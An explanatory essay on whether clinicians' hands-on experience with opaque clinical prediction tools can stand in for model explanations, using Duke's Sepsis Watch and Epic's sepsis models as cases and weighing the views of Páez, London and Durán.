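# Whether practice-based clinical understanding can substitute for explainability of opaque AI tools

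## Opaque clinical tools and what an explanation is for

Hospitals use machine-learning tools, which derive their rules from the records of past patients, to estimate who is about to become seriously ill. Many of these tools produce a risk score or a finding without explaining it. Clinicians then have to decide what to do about the result, and often have to persuade a colleague as well.

Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, put nurses in this position. It estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to have or develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. When a patient's card turned red on an iPad, a nurse elsewhere in the hospital had to phone the emergency physician about someone the nurse had not examined. In *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020),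 one nurse describes giving a name, reporting that the patient has come up as high risk, mentioning something from the chart so that it does not sound like a cold call, and asking whether the doctor is thinking of sepsis. If the doctor asked why the score was high, the nurse could not get an answer from the tool. The fact sheet for staff, reprinted in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020), states that the model provides no rationale for high scores.

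The nurses learned to work with the tool anyway, but philosophers, computer scientists and clinicians disagree about how much that kind of learning is worth. In particular, they disagree about whether people who know from experience what an opaque tool is good for, when it fails and how to act on its output still need an account of how it produces that output. Writers on the subject use "opaque", "explanation" and "understanding" rather loosely, so the terms need defining first.

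### Complexity and secrecy

A tool is opaque when its users cannot tell how it got from a patient's data to its output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons for this: the calculation is too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner keeps it private.

Sepsis Watch is opaque because it is complex. It uses a recurrent neural network, a model that takes in measurements one after another and updates an internal state with each one, and its designers made no deliberate effort to explain the scores. Full disclosure of the model would not have helped much. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that diagnostic models of this general type often contain millions of adjustable numbers, and a doctor who inspected them would not understand the model any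 better.

The first Epic Sepsis Model is a different case. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released it in 2018. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalized logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Someone with the list of weights and some patience could follow the calculation, so to the extent that clinicians could not, it was because the model was proprietary. Epic's second version, released in 2022, is also proprietary, and by Epic's own count 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. It adds together the results of many small decision trees, so it would be hard to follow even if Epic published the formula.

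Opacity also depends on the user, since a data scientist might fully understand a tool that is opaque to a clinician. The clinician's understanding is the one that matters here. Both the nurses and the physicians whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the Sepsis Watch model was valid. *Health Care Professionals' Experience of Using AI*, a systematic review, found similar concerns about clinicians' understanding in ten studies.

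### Explanations of a model

A model explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output or how the model works in general. A graph of how predicted risk rises with age across all patients is a general explanation.

A person can follow the working of an interpretable model directly, so nobody has to construct a separate explanation. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. She reports that a machine-learned list of three rules, which mention only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. A judge could check the list against a defendant's file in a minute. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models are not a sharply bounded class, since models range from fully transparent to lightly constrained, and what makes one readable varies from field to field.

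For an opaque model, developers can add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model gives its output. One popular method, SHAP, divides the difference between a patient's score and the average score among the inputs. If the average risk is 5% and the patient's is 35%, SHAP might assign 12 of the 30 extra percentage points to a blood test, 10 to heart rate and 8 to everything else. For images such as X-rays, the usual equivalent is a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on the result. Both methods approximate the model from outside and may not match what it actually computed.

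All of these are explanations of a model, not of a patient, as Rudin insists. Knowing that a blood test added 12 points to a score shows how the score was calculated, but not why the result was abnormal or whether the patient has sepsis.

### What it is to understand a tool

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asks what state of mind an explanation should produce. One candidate is understanding why a particular output arose, which Páez distinguishes from merely knowing its cause. Somebody who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but may have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped. For Páez, people show understanding by answering such what-if questions. By that standard, a nurse who can repeat that the blood test drove the score does not yet understand the score. The nurse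 would also have to be able to say roughly what the score would have been if the test had come back normal.

Another candidate is understanding the model as a whole by grasping how its parts depend on one another, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Páez argues that understanding a single output is a local version of this, because the answers to what-if questions about that output come from knowledge of the larger system. If that is right, a reason given for one score is of little use to someone who knows nothing else about the model.

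Functional understanding is knowledge of how a system behaves and what it can be used for, without knowledge of how it works inside. Páez illustrates the difference with an example from the psychologists Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner set it to wake her. She can use the clock for years knowing only the second fact.

Páez thinks that this is too little for an AI model. Settling for it, he writes, means trusting the model "as one trusts a reliable oracle". He gives two main reasons. First, a good record describes past data, and a model can become less accurate without warning when patients, equipment or care change (dataset shift), so confidence in the model requires some grasp of the patterns it has learned. Second, when an unexpected output harms someone, a history of accurate predictions does not show who is to blame.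 He also worries that methods aimed at functional understanding will make users feel they understand the model by giving them accounts that are too simple.

The argument from dataset shift seems weaker than Páez makes it. A hospital can discover that accuracy has dropped by testing the tool again on recent patients, without any insight into the model, although such insight might have let someone predict the drop. Re-testing doesn't answer the argument about blame, which is the stronger of the two.

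Páez's scheme has no separate category for know-how, but he accepts that people who adjust a lever and watch what happens acquire causal knowledge that they may be unable to put into words. He thinks a user who varies the inputs to an opaque model and watches the output gets only generalizations with "a very weak inductive base". Nurses on a ward cannot even vary the inputs, since they take the patients who arrive. But they can read the chart and often learn what happened to the patient, so they can compare the score with information that a person experimenting on the model alone does not have.

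### What practice adds

Practice-based understanding is the functional understanding and know-how that clinicians gain by working with a tool. At Duke, nurses began reading a patient's chart before calling the physician, to prepare for the questions they expected. Sendak and colleagues report that the designers had not planned this step. Some of the knowledge the nurses drew on had little to do with software. *Disruption and repair*, a Data & Society talk about the project, mentions their knowledge of the team's schedules.

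Hospital staff can also have a collective understanding, held in routines, records and roles, that no single member has in full. At Duke, a governance committee met monthly, reviewed cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed, and changed the workflow after frontline staff complained. Clinical experts had earlier reviewed charts to set the score at which a patient would count as high risk. A nurse could work to that threshold without knowing how the experts had chosen it.

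Some of the most useful knowledge about a tool is hard to get without data from more cases than one person sees. One example is positive predictive value, the share of a tool's alerts that are correct. At Duke's threshold it was 20%, so four alerts in five were false. The figure also depends on where the tool is used. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of Epic's sepsis tool at four American health systems. To compare them, they set the threshold at each so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases. Positive predictive value was 13% at the University of Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University.

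The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on how common sepsis is. Of every 1,000 patient visits in the Oregon data, about 64 involved sepsis, and the tool caught 38 of those. It also raised false alarms for 12% of the other 936, or 112 visits, so about one alert in four was correct. The tool distinguished septic patients from others best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but only 20% of its alerts there were correct because sepsis was much rarer, at 18 visits in 1,000. A nurse who had learned in Oregon how seriously to take an alert would have to learn it again in Michigan, where seven in eight alerts would be false.

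This is why hospitals need external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place or time other than those it was built on. The first Epic model shows how much can go wrong without it. Researchers often score how well a model ranks patients by risk, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of that model produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83, so in at least one of them it did slightly worse than chance. Hospitals can validate a model externally without knowing how it works, but they need records, analysts and time, and bedside experience is a poor substitute for any of these.

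### Five jobs

*Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, found that clinicians disagreed about whether transparency was necessary. Part of the difficulty is that "explanation" covers several demands. Hatherley and colleagues warn against treating opacity as a single problem with a single solution, and cite three worries identified by the philosopher Krishnan: that clinicians who cannot follow a model's reasoning are not justified in accepting its output, cannot detect bias in it, and cannot rationally settle a disagreement with the model. The demands can be sorted by practical task into five kinds.

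1. **Decide whether to trust this output.** The need is sharpest when tool and clinician disagree, as *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, found. A British biomedical scientist described software that picked out red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia and gave no rationale. The laboratory had to investigate by hand, and staff were left unsure how far to rely on the software.

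2. **Know where the tool tends to fail.** For image-analysis tools, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* sets a minimum: a clinician should know the tool's validated performance, its known failure modes and the make-up of the population behind its training data. Duke's fact sheet, for instance, warned against use in intensive care without further evaluation, since nobody had trained or tested the model there.

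3. **Find and repair faults in the model.** This is work for developers and a hospital's own data staff. Rudin counts troubleshooting as one of the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model (high-stakes decisions are the other). Staff may know very well that a tool misfires on a certain group of patients and still have no idea what to change.

4. **Justify a decision to colleagues and patients.** In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a study of British health professionals, a senior doctor wondered how to explain an alert to a patient without being able to "see the logic" behind it. Sendak and colleagues draw a line here that recurs throughout the debate: a model's outputs do not need to be explainable, they conclude, but clinical decisions do.

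5. **Let someone contest the decision, and hold someone responsible.** Professional guidance leaves responsibility with the clinician even where a tool was involved. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes the strain this causes when the clinician had no realistic way to question the output. A patient who wants to challenge the decision is in a worse position still.

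Practice-based understanding can substitute for explanation if it does these jobs about as well as the model explanations a hospital could actually obtain, flaws included. It doesn't have to match an ideal explanation that nobody can produce. It may also be a good substitute for some jobs and not others. A nurse's experience could be an excellent guide to whether an alert deserves a phone call but no use to the engineer who has to correct the model.

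Some writers argue that clinicians can rely on a tool if it has been tested for reliability and they have experience using it, even if they don't know how the model works. Others argue that clinicians must know why the model produced a given output, because otherwise they can neither justify relying on it nor tell when it is based on something irrelevant. A third group argues that clinicians need an institutional explanation instead, meaning an account of who built, tested, chose and monitors the tool, and why clinicians should rely on it in their hospital.

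## How nurses and doctors worked with Sepsis Watch, an unexplained tool

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. By then the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had spent about 20 hours interviewing its makers and future users, as she recounts in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018). She later wrote up the project with its developers in a paper by Sendak and colleagues, which draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed seven emergency physicians and eight nurses in early 2019, a few months after the launch. People who built the tool co-wrote both the Sendak and Sandhu papers, and four of the 15 clinicians Sandhu's team interviewed had helped to design it. Any resulting bias probably favoured the tool, which makes the unflattering findings easier to believe.

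### A condition without an agreed definition

No single test confirms sepsis. Doctors can test blood for an infection, but culture results come back at 24 and 48 hours, and a patient can deteriorate much faster than that. One clinician told Elish that the diagnosis often comes down to "gut instinct". Even sepsis experts from across the United States often failed to agree on a diagnosis when they reviewed patient cases, and major medical organizations promote different definitions.

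This was a problem for the developers, because someone had to label each past patient as septic or not before the model could learn from them. A group of Duke clinicians wrote a definition that a computer could apply, with thresholds and time windows for the measurements. They aligned it with the measure that the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency uses to assess hospitals. The score is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because it estimates only the chance that a patient will meet Duke's definition within the next four hours.

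Clinicians on the project believed that the hospital failed more often at following up sepsis than at detecting it. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, reports that 1,377 adults developed sepsis in the emergency department between March and August 2018. Only 51% of them received antibiotics, a blood culture and a test for lactate (a chemical that can build up when organs are short of oxygen) within three hours, and 9% died in hospital. The developers therefore devoted most of the application to tracking treatment after a physician had confirmed the diagnosis.

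### From score to phone call

The developers trained the model on the records of about 42,000 hospital stays. It uses fixed facts, such as a patient's earlier illnesses, along with vital signs, laboratory results and medicines as they appear in the record. It also uses recent staff actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, which probably mean that a clinician already suspects an infection. The team had found in earlier work that including such actions made the predictions more accurate.

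The hourly score runs from 0 to 1. Patients who score above 0.6 get a red card, and those at lower risk get an orange or yellow one. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet Duke's definition of sepsis and gives them a black card.

The cards went to the rapid response nurses, a specialized team that cares for patients throughout the hospital. On each 12-hour shift, one nurse took the tablet and had to phone the emergency physician about every patient with a red or black card. If the physician agreed that the patient needed sepsis treatment, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and checked over the following hours that staff completed each step. Otherwise the card went to a list of screened patients. The nurse could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment. Duke had a nurse relay the alerts because an earlier warning system had sent pop-ups straight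 to frontline staff, who cancelled 86% of them. For certain patients, that system had sent more than 100 pop-ups a day.

On an average day during testing, about 7 patients had red cards and 14 had black ones, which would mean about 21 calls. The positive predictive value of 20% applies to the red cards, so about 1.4 of the 7 would be correct. In a week, the nurses would make about 49 calls about red cards, of which about 10 would be right and 39 wrong. A nurse would handle three or four red cards per shift, and on about half of shifts none of them would be correct.

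The 20% doesn't apply to the black cards, because a black card means that a patient has already met a written definition. On these figures, black cards accounted for two-thirds of the calls, so most of what the nurses passed on came from rules that clinicians had written. Sepsis Watch is therefore less purely an opaque tool than its reputation suggests.

The 60% threshold also seems inconsistent with the 20% figure. Duke's fact sheet describes the score as a probability. If it were accurate, at least 60% of patients with red cards should have gone on to meet the definition. Unless the developers counted the two figures differently, anyone who took the score literally would have overestimated these patients' risk at least threefold. The application showed risk mainly as a colour, which may have kept the nurses from making this mistake, although a red card hardly suggests that the alert is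 probably false.

### Why the team left the scores unexplained

The developers chose not to explain the model mainly because hospitals treat sepsis with the same protocol whatever caused it. Elish contrasts this with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood and the right treatment depends on the cause. The developers also doubted that anyone could say what a good explanation of a sepsis score would look like when experts disagree about sepsis itself. One researcher told Elish that people call machine learning a black box, but "the human body is a black box" too.

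Clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability to raise it. The team knew of methods for explaining this kind of network but thought that even with these methods, users could not reliably understand how its inputs related to its outputs. They also pointed out that clinicians rely on laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work.

The argument from treatment is sound once a physician has concluded that the patient has sepsis, but the physicians who asked nurses why a score was high wanted to know whether to believe it. One of them told Sandhu and colleagues that many of the false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease. A physician who knew that a score was based mostly on fast breathing, for example, could have quickly dismissed it for a patient with that disease.

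Disagreement over the definition of sepsis is an even weaker reason for leaving the model unexplained. The model predicted sepsis as Duke's own clinicians had defined it, so the developers could have explained a score in terms of that definition without settling the wider disagreement. Giving up explainability for accuracy is easier to defend, because on Duke's past data the model consistently detected more cases early than the clinical scores and other machine-learning methods the team compared it with.

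### What the team built instead

Because nobody could interpret the model, the researchers felt they had to test it more rigorously. It scored 0.88 out of a perfect 1 for ranking patients by risk among those the team had held back from training, and 0.94 on emergency visits from a later period. For three months before the launch, it ran on live data in a "silent period", when nurses were not yet phoning physicians about its alerts. Clinical leaders used those months to practise with the application and to review 50 high-risk cases, after a three-day delay, to check that the threshold was sensible.

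The team gave staff a one-page summary headed "Model Facts", laid out rather like a medicine label. It covers what the model predicts, how well it has done in tests and when not to use it. It says hospitals should stop using the model if staff raise concerns or if changes in data or patients make it less accurate. It also says the model's accuracy on later episodes of sepsis in a long stay needs further study, because the developers trained it to find a patient's first episode. The space for its performance on future patients is marked "TBD".

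The governance committee included leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, the hospital wards and information technology. It chose the measures for a weekly report on how many patients the tool had flagged and whether they had received treatment on time. It also fixed small practical problems. For instance, a rapid response nurse following up on a late antibiotic at first had to phone a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The committee let the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly.

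An outside safety board of senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer oversaw the project. The clinical team registered a trial in advance, set targets for improvement and discussed switching the tool off if it missed them. The developers watched for dataset shift by tracking the average values of the model's inputs and outputs and displaying the tool's behaviour on a 55-inch monitor in their office.

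Sendak and colleagues estimated that this work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainees who did a good deal of it. It gave physicians reason to think that Sepsis Watch worked in general, but a nurse phoning a sceptical doctor needed something to say about one particular patient.

### What the nurses worked out for themselves

The nurses using Sepsis Watch checked the patient's chart to see why the patient had come in, along with the medical history, test results and medicines. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that the emergency staff's written notes mattered most. Checking the chart was unplanned, but Sandhu and colleagues list it as part of the official workflow, so the hospital may have adopted the nurses' habit as a rule.

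Nurses also learned to avoid calling physicians just before a shift change, and they often discussed several patients from the same part of the department in one call. Some opened by asking whether it was a good time. According to Data & Society, such small talk also helped them judge the physician's mood.

The nurses had reason to be careful. They and the physicians had barely dealt with each other before Sepsis Watch, and some physicians first asked who was calling and whether it had to do with a lawsuit. These physicians feared that if they decided against treatment and the patient turned out to be septic, the call would count against them. Others resented the interruption, especially when the nurse had nothing new to tell them.

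With practice, the nurses became skilled at judging sepsis from digital data on a screen. Nurses normally assess patients in person, and Sendak and colleagues treat this skill as a new kind of expertise. The nurses were modest about it. One told Sandhu and colleagues that if a physician wasn't worried about sepsis, the nurse would not argue, because the physician knew the patient.

One of these habits lost some of the time the developers had built the model to gain. When the record contained little information about a high-risk patient, nurses felt uncomfortable calling the physician and often waited for more to appear. This is understandable, because physicians soon stop listening to a nurse who calls with only a red card to report. The missing explanation may have contributed to the delay, since a nurse who could say what had raised the score would have had something to report straight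 away.

### Misplaced trust and invented explanations

According to Sendak and colleagues, staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted. The researchers base this on observation and patterns of use, and give no figures for how much staff overtrusted the model or how much they adjusted.

Staff also made up their own explanations of how the model worked. *Wired*'s article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a nurse who wrongly believed that the software searched medical records for keywords, and a doctor who advised colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than clinicians. The doctor's belief seems more dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop checking the system.

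A third theory, which is harder to classify, came from an emergency physician who told Sandhu and colleagues that blood cultures must weigh very heavily in the algorithm, because every order for one seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The calls irritated the physician, who had already considered infection and judged it not serious enough for the full sepsis protocol. The theory is plausible because the model updates hourly and uses signs that clinicians suspect an infection. If it was right, some alerts reflected suspicions that physicians already had. The physician couldn't use the tool to check this. If the model had been a kind that has a list of weights, that list would have quickly settled the question.

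Nurses and physicians also judged the tool's accuracy differently. The nurses thought it very good, while physicians trusted it less and mentioned both false alarms and missed cases. One physician had two patients go to intensive care without any call. Part of the difference may come from where each group worked. One nurse judged the tool by the patients who had "popped up on Sepsis Watch" and later arrived on the nurse's cardiac intensive care unit. Those patients were seriously ill, so the alerts were bound to look accurate there. Patients with false alarms mostly went elsewhere, and the emergency physicians dealt with those alarms. The team had also given the nurses data on the programme's success, while several physicians were still asking for feedback on cases they had missed and the tool had caught.

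Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told *Wired* that Elish's findings were more concerning than he had expected. His team changed the training and documentation in response to feedback from the nurses. So practice alone had not corrected the false beliefs. An anthropologist had to notice them, and correcting them meant giving staff a modest, general explanation of how the model worked.

### Reasons about the patient

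When a nurse phoned with details from the patient's chart, the physician heard reasons to suspect sepsis, but neither of them could tell whether those details had produced the model's score. The score might have reflected a lactate test that someone had just carried out, while the nurse talked about the patient's cough.

The signs a nurse finds in a patient's chart may not be what triggered the Sepsis Watch alert, but this often doesn't matter for deciding on treatment. A cough, a fever and a racing heart are grounds for suspecting sepsis whatever led the nurse to open the chart.

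The mismatch matters more if the chart review is also meant to check the model. Much of what a nurse reads in the chart, such as vital signs, test results and medicines, has already gone into the score. A nurse who sees a red card and takes a fast heart rate in the chart as confirmation has counted the same evidence twice. The written notes are not among the inputs that the developers describe, so they give a nurse some independent evidence. The keyword theory could therefore do harm, because a nurse who thinks the software has already searched the notes has no reason to treat them as independent.

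The purpose of the review is also a worry, because people who set out to defend a claim tend to find support for it. According to *Wired*, nurses read the chart to prepare to defend the algorithm's warnings, and Dina Sarro, a nurse who co-led the rapid response team, described gathering information "to arm ourselves for that phone call". Emergency patients are ill, and most of their charts probably contain something that fits sepsis. If four red cards in five are false, a nurse who can find a supporting detail for nearly all of them will make the false ones more persuasive.

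The original rules made this worse by requiring a call about every red card, even when the nurse had read the chart and thought the alert was mistaken. The hospital later dropped the requirement for patients whose physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment, but that exception depended on the physician's judgement, not the nurse's. Neither Sendak's nor Sandhu's group counts how often the chart changed a nurse's mind about an alert, though that figure would be the best evidence of whether the nurses were testing alerts or just defending them.

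There were some protections. The physician made the decision, and had usually seen the patient or soon would. The nurse quoted earlier ended the call by asking whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis, which let the doctor say no. A hospital could add another safeguard with little effort by having nurses report the evidence both for and against sepsis.

Sendak and colleagues distinguish model outputs, which need no explanation, from clinical decisions, which do. This distinction fits how Duke used Sepsis Watch. Physicians there did not have to treat a patient because of a score, and they could base any decision to treat on the chart and the examination. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that getting from the score to such a decision took a great deal of work.

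The distinction works less well for the patients the tool was supposed to help most. The developers promoted the model by showing staff cases in which it had detected sepsis hours before the clinical diagnosis. In such cases the chart may contain little evidence of sepsis. One nurse complained that physicians declined to treat patients with stable vital signs, although the aim was to act before they became unstable. Sandhu and colleagues likewise found that clinicians were often uncomfortable trusting a prediction when they could see no clear symptoms. The nurse can then point to little in the patient's condition to support treatment, and the physician has to act on the score or wait.

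The score's track record can justify some actions even then. A one-in-five chance of sepsis is a good reason to re-examine the patient or order a blood test, and physicians who distrusted an alert still reported taking such steps. It is much less clear whether that chance justifies giving antibiotics to a patient who looks well. The conclusion that outputs need no explanation holds for a tool that prompts clinicians to check the patient again, provided that the check can find something.

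### Who did the work, and whether patients benefited

In *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report from Data & Society, Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call the nurses' efforts repair work, meaning the social and practical labour by which staff make a disruptive tool fit their workplace. Nurses using Sepsis Watch raised possible diagnoses with senior doctors about patients the nurses had never seen, which upset the hospital's usual order. The nurses did most of the repair work, and much of it was managing other people's irritation. Elish and Watkins describe building a system as typically elite and masculine work, and argue that hospitals and developers tend to overlook repair work because they value building a system above the daily effort of making it function.

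Several nurses took pride in the new role, and one preferred it to the physical work of an intensive care unit. But the developers avoided the work of explaining the model, and the nurses then spent part of every shift finding something to say in place of an explanation. A hospital comparing an opaque tool with an explained one should count that time. The 8,000 hours cover putting the tool in place, but the phone calls continue for as long as the hospital uses it.

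It is also hard to tell how much the tool helped patients. The registered trial, NCT03655626, compares care before and after the launch. Its main measure is whether patients received the recommended treatment on time, and its secondary measures include deaths and length of stay. In July 2020, Sendak and colleagues reported the baseline figures and wrote that analysis of the effects was still under way. The fact sheet, published some months earlier, claims that the workflow improved treatment but gives no numbers.

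Public claims went further than this. Karen Hao wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the tool had "dramatically reduced" deaths from sepsis, and in the same sentence that the trial's results were due in 2021 (excerpted in Low, 2020, *How Human Collaboration Helped An AI Tool To Fight Hospital Deaths Succeed*). Hospital managers made a similar claim about the quality of care, according to *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of the Data & Society report of the same name. These claims are weak evidence of a benefit because they were made before the results came out.

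Even a large improvement would be hard to attribute to the model, because it launched alongside training, weekly reports, someone to chase late antibiotics and several phone calls a day about sepsis. In Royer's account, Elish and Watkins wonder whether care improved because the nurses' calls kept sepsis on physicians' minds rather than because of the alerts. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues of being constantly aware of "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" and half expecting the phone to ring. Calls from a nurse about patients chosen by a much simpler rule might have produced similar vigilance.

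Sendak and colleagues considered randomizing patients but decided against it, partly because staff trained to use the tool would have carried their new habits over to patients in the comparison group. They suggest a later trial could randomize whole sites. That would better estimate the effect of Sepsis Watch compared with ordinary care. To test whether the missing explanation mattered, a hospital would have to keep the nurses and phone calls the same and vary only whether the score came with an explanation.

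## The case that reliability and practice are enough

Some philosophers would say that Duke owed its staff no explanation of Sepsis Watch as long as it could show that the tool worked. Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On this view, clinicians are justified in using an opaque tool's output once the tool has passed the kind of tests that drugs and medical devices have to pass.

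The view is respectable but disputed. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, covers 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and finds neither a consensus nor a trend. Two philosophers come up repeatedly in the papers. Luciano Floridi wants explainability to join autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice as a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, while Alex London thinks accuracy matters more than explainability.

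### Treatments that nobody could explain

London begins by noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) add that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew why. Hardly anyone thinks that ships' surgeons should have withheld it until they understood how it worked.

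Plausible theories have also misled doctors and made mistaken treatments harder to give up. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less extensive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took it were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than those who did not.

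London adds that doctors' own reasoning is often opaque. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for a patient who is older and sicker than anyone in the trials, the doctor draws on associations built over years, and another doctor with the same facts might decide differently. It would be odd to demand more explanation from software than from doctors.

London concludes that hospitals should demand validation before explanation and should not reject a more accurate tool because it is opaque. His standard for validation is strict. Developers should name the exact task a tool is for, much as a drug's label lists its uses, and test it on data from varied settings. They should then compare it with ordinary care in a prospective trial that measures what happens to patients, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. In the year London's essay appeared, Sparrow and Hatherley observed in *The promise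 and perils of AI in medicine* (2019) that few of the promising results in AI diagnosis had been clinically validated. Duke tested Sepsis Watch carefully but launched it without trial results. London's argument therefore supports fewer tools than hospitals already use.

The mastectomy story shows that an explanation cannot replace a trial, but it does not show that an explanation is worthless once the trial is over. Pierce and colleagues take a middle position that seems about right. They hold that accuracy is enough to justify treating a current patient, but that causal explanations are still worth pursuing because they improve the care of future patients.

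They also point out that a hospital has to know exactly what outcome a tool predicts accurately. Acute kidney injury is a rapid loss of kidney function, and a review they cite found 44 different definitions of it among the models built to predict it. Most of the models claimed to follow the same international standard, but most versions of the definition left out urine output, the standard's strongest predictor of how patients fare. A hospital could validate such a model thoroughly and still misread its alerts. Developers can remedy this by stating clearly how they defined the condition, without explaining how the network works.

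The 2025 review has a more mathematical argument for putting accuracy first. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but hospitals choose among existing models, and the best of those may well be a simple one. The argument is also only about the model's accuracy, while patients depend on what a clinician does with the model.

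None of this does much to support practice, so anyone who wants practice to count needs another argument. London complains in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overrate their own predictions and undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate risk from past cases. If he is right, a nurse's sense of when to believe a tool deserves some suspicion too.

### Computational reliabilism

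Durán and Jongsma (2021) base their argument in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People with good eyesight who see a cup on the table are justified in believing it is there, even if they know no optics. Computational reliabilism extends this to software. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, staff are justified in trusting the dose it gives, even if they can't follow the calculation.

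The difficulty is to tell a reliable program from one that has merely been lucky so far. Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with real data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects something central to the model or an accident of how they built it.
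- **A history of implementations:** they look at which methods have succeeded or failed before.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

In Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025), the list also includes how well a program fits established science and whether its results survive debate and replication. It includes these because good predictions can be worthless. Two computer scientists trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals, and it scored 0.95 out of 1. Durán argues that this result could not justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, not on facial features such as the curve of a mouth.

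Practice contributes to reliability through expert knowledge, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives practice a larger role by treating how well people and an AI system complement each other as a further sign of reliability. The nurse and the tool are then judged together. At Duke, that would mean measuring how often the nurses were right about the red cards, as well as how often the cards were right.

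Computational reliabilism fits Sepsis Watch awkwardly. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, but four in five red cards were false. The theory therefore cannot justify a nurse's belief that a patient with a red card has sepsis. It can justify the belief that the patient has about a one-in-five chance of sepsis, but that figure came from Duke's testing, not from the score, so the nurse's justification depends on someone having done the tests and passed on the result.

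Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations would not help much, because the method that produces them is an algorithm too. Someone who relies on a heat map to show how a model works needs a reason to believe the heat map, and a second explanation would raise the same problem. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, though not to interpretable models. It also fits poorly with the rest of their theory, because if testing can make an opaque diagnostic tool trustworthy, it can presumably do the same for an opaque explanation method. Durán and Jongsma also recommend transparency as an additional indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

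Cases where the doctor and the tool disagree are harder. The theory seems to recommend siding with whichever is more reliable, but *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that reliability can be assessed at many levels, and that the more reliable party may differ from one level to another. Suppose a tool is right for 90% of all patients and doctors are right for 85%, but among patients with chronic lung disease the figures are 60% for the tool and 80% for doctors. The doctor should overrule the tool for a patient with lung disease, but only someone who knows the figures for that group can tell. Experience may suggest where to look for such differences, but records are needed to confirm them.

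### What a laboratory knows and a hospital can know

Sepsis Watch's developers make a practical version of the same argument when they compare the tool with laboratory tests, since physicians know roughly how often a blood test gives a misleading result and act on it without knowing the chemistry. The 2025 review reports a similar argument about magnetic resonance imaging, which doctors use every day although few could explain how the scanner works.

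The comparison holds for the machinery, but physicians usually know a lot about what a blood test measures, even when they know nothing about how the analyser measures it. A physician who sees a high lactate knows that a seizure can raise it as well as sepsis, and can ask whether the patient has had a seizure. A risk score does not measure any one thing in the body, so clinicians have no similar list of other explanations to check. They have to compile one from experience, as did the Duke physician who noticed that many false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease. This looks like the best argument for practice in the debate, because experience supplied something that the tool's designers had not.

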